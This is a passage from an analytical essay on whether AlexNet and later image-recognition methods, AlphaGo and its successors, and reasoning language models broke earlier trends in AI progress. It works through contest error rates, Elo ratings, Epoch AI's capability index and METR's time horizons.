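| Best hand-designed entries, 2010 to 2012 | 9.8 years | 12.7 years | 16.9 years |
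| XRCE's own entries, 2010 to 2011 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

The XRCE figures are the least convincing because that team was catching up with the leader in 2010 and its error rose to 27.1% in 2012. The second row uses results from three contests, so it is a better guide to what would have happened without AlexNet, but it may exaggerate the gap. Many dog breeds look alike, so the categories added in 2012 probably made the test harder and hid some progress by the older methods. If the hand-designed programs had kept improving by 2.4 points a year, their best error in 2012 would have been 23.4%, which is 2.8 points lower than it was. For the 90 new categories alone to account for that difference, error on them would have to be about 31 points higher than on the ones they replaced, which is a lot but possible for similar breeds.

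AI Impacts' finding is correct for the series it is based on, but it is not strong evidence that AlexNet stayed close to the trend. The contest results are about as consistent with a jump of more than ten years as with a jump of four years.

### A steeper slope after 2012

AlexNet's initial lead reduced image recognition error less than the faster progress that followed. Winning error fell by 8.5% between 2010 and 2011, then by an average of 33% a year between 2012 and 2017, when it reached 2.25%. At the earlier rate, it would not have reached that level until 2038. With AlexNet's lead but no faster progress afterwards, it would have done so in 2034, four years sooner. The faster progress brought the date forward by another 17 years.

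AlexNet looks like the first result on a new, steeper trend that began at roughly the error rate the old methods had reached, so there may have been no separate one-time drop. A line fitted to the logarithms of the winning errors from 2012 to 2017 and extended back a year gives an error of about 24% for 2011, compared with the actual 25.8%.

The winning results alone are not enough to confirm that the slope changed. A single straight line through the logarithms of all eight errors, with a fall of 33% a year, fits quite well. Adding a bend in 2011 reduces the sum of squared gaps by 37%. With eight data points, the reduction would have to be about 40% for the bent line to score better on the Bayesian information criterion, so the two lines are almost tied. Only two of the results come from before the change, so 2011 could have been just a slow year on a steep trend.

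Most of the evidence that error fell more slowly in earlier years comes from outside the list of winners. The hand-designed programs of 2012 did no better than those of 2011. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* describes "years of nothing" in object detection, the task of finding every object in a photograph, before accuracy began to rise in 2012 or 2013. Error probably did begin to fall faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

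The ImageNet contest added object detection in 2013, and the detection results show a second switch to deep networks. The 2013 winner still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to adjust its scores. Its average precision was 23% (higher is better). The 2014 winner was built around a deep network and scored 44%, and by 2017 the best score was 73%. The 2014 winner also had more training data, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each of the two additions to the data raised the score by only one to four points.

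Greater effort and spending, which the new technique made worthwhile, would also have contributed to the steeper slope. AlexNet's victory attracted many more researchers to the contest. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams in the first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. According to Park and colleagues, entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016. Teams also trained their networks with more computing power.

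### Very deep residual networks

AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights, and the networks that did well in 2014 had about 20. Adding more layers eventually made networks harder to train and less accurate. In 2015 a team at Microsoft solved this problem with residual networks, or ResNets. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so it only needs to learn a correction to that input. If no correction is useful, the block can leave the signal almost unchanged. This design let the team train a network with 152 layers.

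ResNet reduced the winning error from 6.7% to 3.57% in one year. Error had been falling by about 36% a year since AlexNet, and at that rate the same improvement would have taken 1.4 years, so ResNet was about five months ahead of the trend. Measured in percentage points, it was slightly behind the trend. The new design probably kept progress going, because networks without it had become difficult to extend, but nobody could identify its arrival from the error rates alone.

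The effect of the later design change is easier to see in the contest's localisation task, where a program also had to draw a box around the object it named. The winning error fell from 34.2% in 2012 to 25.3% in 2014, then to 9% in 2015. The 2015 drop is a jump of 5.9 years on a logarithmic scale and 2.7 years on the raw scale. The logarithmic figure is larger than AlexNet's 4.1 years in classification, measured against the previous winners. The same change in design can therefore produce a jump on one measure and almost none on another, even with the same photographs.

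Residual networks were a refinement by the definition used here, because they were still convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs. The next two changes departed further from earlier methods.

### Transformers and captions

The classification contest ended in 2017, but researchers continued to report results on ImageNet, usually as top-1 accuracy. AlexNet's was about 63%.

In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which replaces convolutions with a design from language models. It cuts a photograph into small square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. At each layer, the network compares every patch with every other one to determine which are relevant to it. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. But a transformer starts with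 fewer built-in assumptions about images, so it typically needs more data to do well.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) lists how much several well-known models improved on AlexNet. Adding these gains to AlexNet's accuracy puts ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network from 2016, at about 81%. BiT-L, a much larger convolutional network, reached about 87% in 2019. The transformer ViT-H/14 reached about 88% in 2020, only 0.6 points more than BiT-L, and a larger transformer, ViT-e, reached about 91% in 2022.

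| Period | Change | Average yearly fall in top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, both convolutional | 13% |
| 2019 to 2022 | BiT-L to ViT-e, convolutional to transformer | 10% |

These models are not a complete list of the records, but they suggest that accuracy neither jumped nor rose faster when transformers replaced convolutions. One reason may be that transformers pull ahead only as computing budgets grow, so their gains would likely appear gradually. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same computing budget as a convolutional network from 1989 and found that it performed poorly.

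The third change was in the training data. Researchers began to use hundreds of millions of images with accompanying text from the internet, instead of photographs that people had sorted into fixed categories. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. It could then classify a photograph by checking which category name fitted best, without ImageNet's labelled training examples. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 76%, roughly that of a ResNet from 2015 and more than ten points below the record at the time. In 2022 Google's CoCa combined captions with labels and reached 91.0% after further training on ImageNet, less than a point above the best results of the year before.

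Training on captions made image recognition far more flexible, because a user could add a new category by typing its name. ImageNet accuracy does not measure this flexibility, so the new approach barely shows up in the series.

### How the series ended

By the end of the contest, programs were making fewer mistakes than people. Russakovsky and colleagues had a person study the categories and then label 1,500 test photographs, and estimated that person's top-5 error at 5.1%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) says machines passed this level in 2015 and improved more slowly over the next five years. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says the organisers retired the classification task once the winning error was below 2.5%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* later listed ImageNet among the benchmarks that AI had saturated.

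Wrong labels were rare. When the organisers checked 1,500 test photographs, they found five errors, or 0.3%. Incomplete labels were a much bigger problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet photographs have more than one plausible label. If each of these had two equally good labels and a program chose between them at random, it would disagree with the official label on about half of them. Its top-1 accuracy would then be about 90%, even if it recognised everything perfectly. The best models have done slightly better than this, perhaps because they learned which label the annotators tended to prefer.

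The top-5 rule avoids some of these disagreements but creates another distortion. If the official label is "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is scored as correct, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects visible in the street behind the dog is scored as wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka also report that the differences between models shrank when experts supplied several acceptable labels for each photograph. Some of the later gains may therefore have come from matching ImageNet's labelling conventions more closely.

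Researchers had also used the same test photographs for years and might have tuned their models to them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models performed about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same, and the gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models. If models had been increasingly tuned to the old photographs, the gap should have grown. Recht's team attributed the gap to small differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected. The error rates in the series therefore underestimate error on other photographs, but the progress over time was real.

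### Separating algorithms from computing power

When accuracy nears its ceiling, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy can still fall. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation various networks needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They trained each network to that level, then multiplied the operations per photograph by the number of photographs processed. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

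GoogLeNet alone reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 4.3 in 2014. ResNet never held the efficiency record at that level of accuracy, although later record-holders used its residual connections. The computation needed to match a ResNet, which is a harder target, halved every 17 months, nearly the same rate as for AlexNet. These totals are approximate. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if the original team had stopped training AlexNet when its accuracy was almost at its final value.

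This approach cannot measure the change of method in 2012 because it starts with AlexNet, whose accuracy no earlier program had matched. Hernandez and Brown suspect that scaling up an older system to match AlexNet would have taken an enormous amount of computation, and that their figure therefore greatly understates algorithmic progress over the period.

Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model of 124 systems to estimate how accuracy depends on computing power, the amount of training data and the year of publication, treating the effect of the year as the effect of better algorithms. They found that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The halving time depends heavily on the accuracy chosen, falling from nearly eight months at 60% accuracy to less than one month at 88%.

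Their model also divides each improvement among its causes, averaging over every order in which the inputs could have changed. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, it attributes 71% of the gain to algorithms and 29% to computing power. This estimate needs some caution because the paper lists the improvement as 24 points, while its other figures imply about 18. Between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-H/14, algorithms account for only 30% of the gain, computing power for 45% and additional data for 25%. Later accuracy gains thus came mostly from larger training runs, which can continue to grow when researchers change designs.

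Neither study can show whether a new design changed the pace of algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few early systems to estimate anything more detailed, and they warn against concluding that the true rate was constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses their nine-month halving time as one of its four measures of efficiency progress.

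## Did computer Go stay on trend before and after AlphaGo?

Go programs went through two changes of method in less than ten years. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search replaced the chess-style search that earlier programs used. In 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with deep neural networks and became the first to beat a professional player in an even game on a full-sized board. AlphaGo is now a standard example in arguments about whether a new method can break a trend. But the earlier trend is poorly documented, and estimates of AlphaGo's lead over it can range from about one year of progress to more than ten.

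### Why chess-style search failed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. The gap between two players' ranks is the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. For example, a 6 kyu player needs nine extra stones against a 4 dan player. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

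Go requires a much larger search than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 250, compared with 35 in chess. Looking eight moves ahead therefore means examining about 15 quintillion sequences, nearly seven million times as many as in chess.

Alpha-beta search also needs a good way to evaluate the positions it reaches, and nobody could write one for Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) explains that counting pieces works well in chess, but in Go a player with less territory often has a better strategic position that compensates. A stone placed early can also affect the game hundreds of moves later. The best formulas judged positions about as well as a beginner, so searching deeper mostly found the best route to a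 position the program had misjudged.

Go programs were very weak in the 1990s. Strong players could beat them even after giving them a head start of 25 to 30 stones, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Go Intellect, which won the 1994 World Computer Go Championship, lost all three of its games against young players despite a 15-stone head start.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search does without an evaluation formula. The program plays the game out to the end many times, choosing moves for both sides partly at random, and judges each candidate move by how often it leads to a win. Gradually it builds a tree of the most promising continuations. Until its time runs out, it repeats four steps:

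1. Starting from the current position, it follows the tree downwards, picking the move with the highest score at each point.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves. This is a roll-out.
3. It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position it passed through in the tree.
4. It adds one new position to the tree, the first one it reached in the roll-out.

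In the best-known version, the score in the first step is:

score = wins ÷ visits + C × √(ln(total simulations) ÷ visits)

The first part is the move's success rate so far. The second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size. Suppose that after 100 simulations move A has won 48 times out of 80 and move B has won 10 times out of 20. With C at 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. A has the better record, but the program tries B next because it has tried B less often.

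A bad move can look good at first because a random opponent often misses the right reply. As results accumulate, the first step steers both sides towards stronger moves, and the estimates become more accurate. With a large enough bonus and unlimited time, the program would find the best move.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used Monte-Carlo tree search to win the Computer Olympiad on the small 9 by 9 board, which *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes as a breakthrough. Programmers then refined the method. For example, MoGo shared results between positions in which the same move was available, and favoured moves that experts had played in similar local patterns.

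### Ranks on the KGS server

Go programs can play people on KGS, an online server, and earn a rank on the human scale. According to Gelly and colleagues, the strongest classical programs had reached 6 kyu before Monte Carlo programs arrived. By early 2012, Zen, a Monte Carlo program, was ranked 4 dan, in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. The best programs had improved by nine ranks in roughly six years, or about 1.5 ranks a year.

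Computer Go improved gradually. Programs first held low dan ranks on the KGS Go server in 2009. They also beat the professional Aoba Kaori with smaller handicaps over time. Crazy Stone won with eight and seven stones in 2008, and Zen won with six in 2010.

Grace estimated a slower rate from several records of computer Go, about one stone a year for three decades. One version of Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS from 2009, and a list of other programs there shows a similar pace. For the years before 2000, she used a contest in which the best program played talented teenagers for a prize. Its results suggest slightly less than one stone a year, but progress was uneven. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three-year period.

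On these figures, the rate of improvement barely changed when Monte Carlo tree search arrived. But the early ratings are a weak basis for comparison. Grace cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the leading classical program The Many Faces of Go, that programs seldom played in human tournaments before KGS, so their ratings from those years are informed guesses. Handicap games are not a reliable substitute, because players who knew a program's weaknesses could give it a much larger handicap and still win.

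A different problem with KGS is that operators can run their programs on any hardware they like. Grace found that doubling the number of simulations added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. An operator who quadrupled a program's computing power could therefore gain nearly a whole rank without improving the software.

If the best program had improved by one rank a year from 6 kyu in 2006, it would have reached 1 dan by 2012. Zen was three ranks higher by then. So the new method probably put computer Go about three years ahead of its earlier trend, but the gain came over several years, without an obvious jump. The data are too poor to show this with much confidence.

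Progress then slowed to about half a rank a year. Zen was 4 dan in early 2012, and by 2015 both Zen and Crazy Stone had reached only 6 dan. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) described programs as still far weaker than the best humans, though they had greatly narrowed the gap.

### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to select which moves to consider and estimate who was winning. These were convolutional networks, which had transformed image recognition three years earlier, and they processed the board as a 19 by 19 image.

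The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong KGS players. On new positions, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result from another research group. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

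The value network estimates which side will win from a given position. At first DeepMind trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result, so the network memorised results and did poorly on new games. The team solved this by training it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

During the search, AlphaGo replaces the bonus in the Monte Carlo formula with one that is proportional to:

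policy network's probability for the move ÷ (1 + visits)

AlphaGo's search starts with moves that look natural to a strong player and shifts towards those that turn out well. It evaluates each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast roll-out. The policy network trained only on human games worked better in the search than the self-play version, even though the self-play version was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, whereas self-play concentrates on a single best one.

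### Results against programs and a professional

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against five other programs. On DeepMind's Elo scale, it was rated 2890, and Crazy Stone, the best of the others, was rated 1929. Silver and colleagues equate a 230-point lead, which gives a 79% chance of winning, with about one amateur dan rank on the KGS server, so AlphaGo's 961-point lead was worth about 4.2 ranks.

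Handicap games give nearly the same estimate. Crazy Stone received four stones, which under the rules used were equivalent to three free moves and offset a gap of about 3.5 ranks. AlphaGo still won 77% of the games, which adds another 0.9 ranks and brings its total lead to about 4.4 ranks.

A larger version of AlphaGo, running on many machines, was rated 3140. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, a two-dan professional and the reigning European champion, and won their formal match 5–0. It also won three of their five informal games, which had shorter time limits. Winning eight of ten games suggests a lead of about 240 rating points, so AlphaGo was clearly stronger than Fan Hui but less dominant than the formal score implies.

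AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware, as DeepMind showed by giving different versions two seconds a move:

| Processors | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Adding a second GPU gained 557 points, or 2.4 ranks. Going from eight GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, gained only 278 points.

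### How many years ahead?

Crazy Stone's rating is for its 2015 version, so AlphaGo's lead needs almost no adjustment for the time between the two programs. The table converts that lead into years of progress at three earlier rates: the pace from 2006 to 2012, Grace's long-run average, and the pace from 2012 to 2015.

| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone | At 1.5 ranks a year | At 1 rank a year | At 0.5 ranks a year |
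|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 252 points | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Eight GPUs, no value network | 487 points | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Eight GPUs | 961 points | 2.8 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 176 GPUs | 1,211 points | 3.5 years | 5.3 years | 10.5 years |

AlphaGo meets AI Impacts' ten-year standard only if its largest version is compared with the slowest trend. The long-run average is probably the best baseline, because a few good or bad years affect it less. AlphaGo was four to five years ahead of that average, while NNUE was only 1.7 years ahead in chess.

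In January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described the result as at least a decade ahead of trend and attributed the figure to DeepMind's paper. But in that paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a victory over a professional was at least ten years away, which describes expectations rather than the trend. Some people had expected it much sooner. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in ranks and predicted superhuman play within about four years.

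### Hardware, team size and separate records

Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy and progress, argued soon after the announcement that much of the apparent leap came from greater resources. Reportedly, no earlier Go program had used a cluster close in size to AlphaGo's largest. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while individuals or pairs had written Zen, Crazy Stone and many other programs. In Brundage's view, comparing AlphaGo's largest version with Crazy Stone confuses two separate trends, one for small teams with modest computers and one for large teams with enormous ones. There was no earlier trend of the second kind for AlphaGo to break, because nobody had seriously attempted such a project before.

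The table of leads supports part of this argument. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about one rank better than Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors. Much of AlphaGo's lead therefore disappears with less hardware. Even this version, though, had 48 processors and used networks DeepMind had trained on 50 GPUs for weeks.

But better hardware alone would not have brought older programs to AlphaGo's level. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with both neural networks switched off, on the same 48-processor machine. This version, an ordinary Monte Carlo program with fairly simple roll-outs, was rated 1457, well below Crazy Stone. At 100 points per doubling of processors, Crazy Stone would have gained at most about 520 points from running on 1,202 ordinary processors, which would still have left it nearly 700 points, or three ranks, behind the largest AlphaGo. This calculation ignores the GPUs, but older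 Go programs weren't designed to use them. Neural networks allowed AlphaGo to use GPUs to play better, so the gains from hardware and from the new method cannot be fully separated.

Keeping separate records also does not entirely remove the break. On a chart restricted to single machines, the eight-GPU version was still 4.2 ranks ahead of every earlier program. Brundage's adjustment works best against the largest claims, such as the figure of ten years or more.

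According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky responds to this kind of adjustment by arguing that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual beforehand. A forecaster who followed KGS ranks in early 2015 would not have had a chart of strength by team size and number of GPUs. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump.

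### Neural networks were already improving

The best Go ratings before AlphaGo barely reflected how quickly neural networks were improving, because the strongest programs did not yet use them. Without searching ahead, an earlier convolutional network had won 11% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program ranked 2 dan on KGS. AlphaGo's self-play policy network won 85%, also without search. The difference is about 660 Elo points, or nearly three ranks, and the two results appeared roughly a year apart.

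Other developers were also adding neural networks to their search. Facebook's program darkforest improved by two or three dan within a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan. If we count that version, rather than Crazy Stone, as the previous best program, AlphaGo's lead shrinks by about one rank, to 3.2 ranks on a single machine and 4.3 on many machines.

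DeepMind's test of AlphaGo without the value network suggests that about half of its single-machine lead over Crazy Stone came from the approach that others were already pursuing. With the policy network guiding the search and roll-outs judging positions, the program was rated 2416, which is 487 points above Crazy Stone. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points. Without DeepMind, other programs would probably have made the first gain within a year or two, but it is harder to say when they would have made the second.

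Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a passage arguing that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology yet still broke the trend in Go. This fits DeepMind's tests. Convolutional networks, self-play and tree search all existed before 2015, but combining them produced a much stronger program than any earlier one.

### From Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 a new version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) takes 2017 as a reasonable date for superhuman play, at least 30 years after programs passed human beginners.

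The last version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself. It combines the policy and value networks into one and drops roll-outs (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). At each position, the program runs a search that usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

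After three days of training, Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. The last column below shows how many years each version's gain would have taken at the earlier rate of one rank a year, minus the time since the previous version.

| Version | Date | Hardware in rating tests | Elo rating | Gain beyond trend |
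|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 | 5.3 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 | 2.2 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 | 4.0 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 | 0.6 years |

By October 2017, the best Go program was about 12 years ahead of the pre-AlphaGo trend, although no single version had made a ten-year jump. The first AlphaGo contributed less than half of that lead.

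Master and Zero each played on one computer, so the later gains did not come from using larger machines during play. Much of the improvement came from better network design. DeepMind trained several networks on the same set of Zero's games and found that using residual networks, the design that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks added around another 600. Together these gains are nearly as large as the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Zero.

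DeepMind also used far more computing power for training. Master and Zero are outliers even among the largest AI systems of their time. Including them in a trend fitted to the training computation of large systems hardly changes the slope but makes the estimate much noisier. A line through only the record-setting systems fits much better without them. Some of the rise in Go strength therefore reflects one company's unusually large increase in training computation, which could not have continued at the same rate for long.

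The highest ratings also call for some caution. *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. At that level the ratings depend on games between closely related programs, which may exaggerate progress, as they appear to in chess. The conversion of 230 points to a rank comes from amateurs on KGS.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

Ratings kept rising quickly after the first AlphaGo, so a single jump cannot explain the whole record. From October 2015 to October 2017 they rose by 2,041 points, or about 1,020 a year, compared with the old pace of one rank, or 230 points, a year. If the real gain was a third smaller than the rating gain, as Kaufman found with chess engines, progress was still about three times as fast as before.

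The first AlphaGo looks like a sudden jump of four or five years' progress because DeepMind did not disclose the project until the program was far ahead. It may have been a visible point on a steeper line that had started earlier. Extending AlphaGo's line backwards at 1,020 points a year gives Crazy Stone's rating in about August 2014. Issawiki raises the question of whether progress was also abrupt inside DeepMind. Answering it would require ratings for unpublished versions, but the 2016 paper includes only ratings for reduced versions of the finished program, not a dated series of the team's attempts.

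The public record therefore shows a jump in 2015 followed by a steeper slope for two years. The steeper slope had the larger effect, accounting for about seven of the 12 years gained by October 2017. It is unclear whether that slope lasted. DeepMind moved on from Go, and open-source engines such as Leela Zero and KataGo took up the self-play approach. AlphaGo Zero never played in a public rating pool with them, so their ratings can't be used to extend DeepMind's series.

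## Did language models' capability scores stay on trend when reasoning models arrived?

Two broad measures of language models' ability have risen about twice as fast as before since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers began training such models in 2024 on problems in mathematics and programming whose results a computer can check. AlphaGo had learned in a similar way from games against itself, because a game of Go ends with a clear winner. There is good evidence that progress sped up, but it is less clear when the change began and how much of it came from the new training.

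### Learning from checkable problems

To turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or coding tasks that come with tests. A common form of the training repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its working before each answer.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each correct attempt a reward of one and each wrong attempt zero.
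3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

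The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Checking a step or trying a different approach tends to produce more correct answers, so the model comes to do both more often. Its reasoning gets longer as a result, which takes more computing power for each answer.

This kind of training is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

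### How the two scales work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) links its benchmarks with a method from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in the same way:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance.

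The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%. So C is two units above B and four above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice, a computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

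Benchmark results show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them depends on the formula used to turn results into scores. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and bend a straight trend. A change of slope on the ECI is therefore more convincing if it also appears on a scale with different units.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced such a scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Longer tasks are usually harder for the models too, and a simple curve describes the relationship:

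chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and s is 1, it completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs.

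Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithms. A constant doubling time then appears as a straight line.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and two indices of its own. One combined several mathematics benchmarks. The other came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems for which models have to write working code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

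| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and pace |
| A line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises, by a shrinking percentage each year |
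| Exponential | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted the next six months, which penalises a flexible curve that follows old data closely but predicts badly. For the ECI, it started with records up to June 2024, then added one record at a time and repeated the test. Epoch AI also checked whether removing any one result would change which curve did best.

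Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these measures, the best predictions came from using separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a one-time jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so in one step.

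Epoch AI's earlier search for a single bend in the ECI had found a similar result. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The bent line scored 47.0 on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, and a straight line scored 50.4. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in about 80% of the samples. The size of the increase was quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier slope.

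On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend. A computer can score these tasks automatically, so if the result is right, being easy to check would not be enough for faster progress, and developers would also have to train models for that kind of work.

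### A small jump and a steeper line

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison. It fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set records since GPT-4 and another to the 13 reasoning models that had done so since o1-mini. The ECI rose by 6 points a year (6.4 before rounding) on the non-reasoning line and by 14 on the reasoning line. The table compares the two lines, with the non-reasoning line extended beyond February 2025.

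| Date | Old line | Reasoning line | Gap | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 2.8 |

When reasoning models arrived, scores jumped by about nine months' worth of earlier progress, less than half the jump that NNUE brought in chess. Scores then rose nearly eight points a year faster than before, and within about seven months this faster growth had added as much as the jump. By June 2026, it accounted for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the top score and the old trend. Claude Fable 5, which held the record by then, scored 162.5, about 19 points above the old trend and nearly three years ahead of it.

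At first, there was little reason to abandon the old trend line. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, just below 137.7, the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. The first clear departure came in December, when the full o1 model scored 142.7 and the top of the range was about 139.

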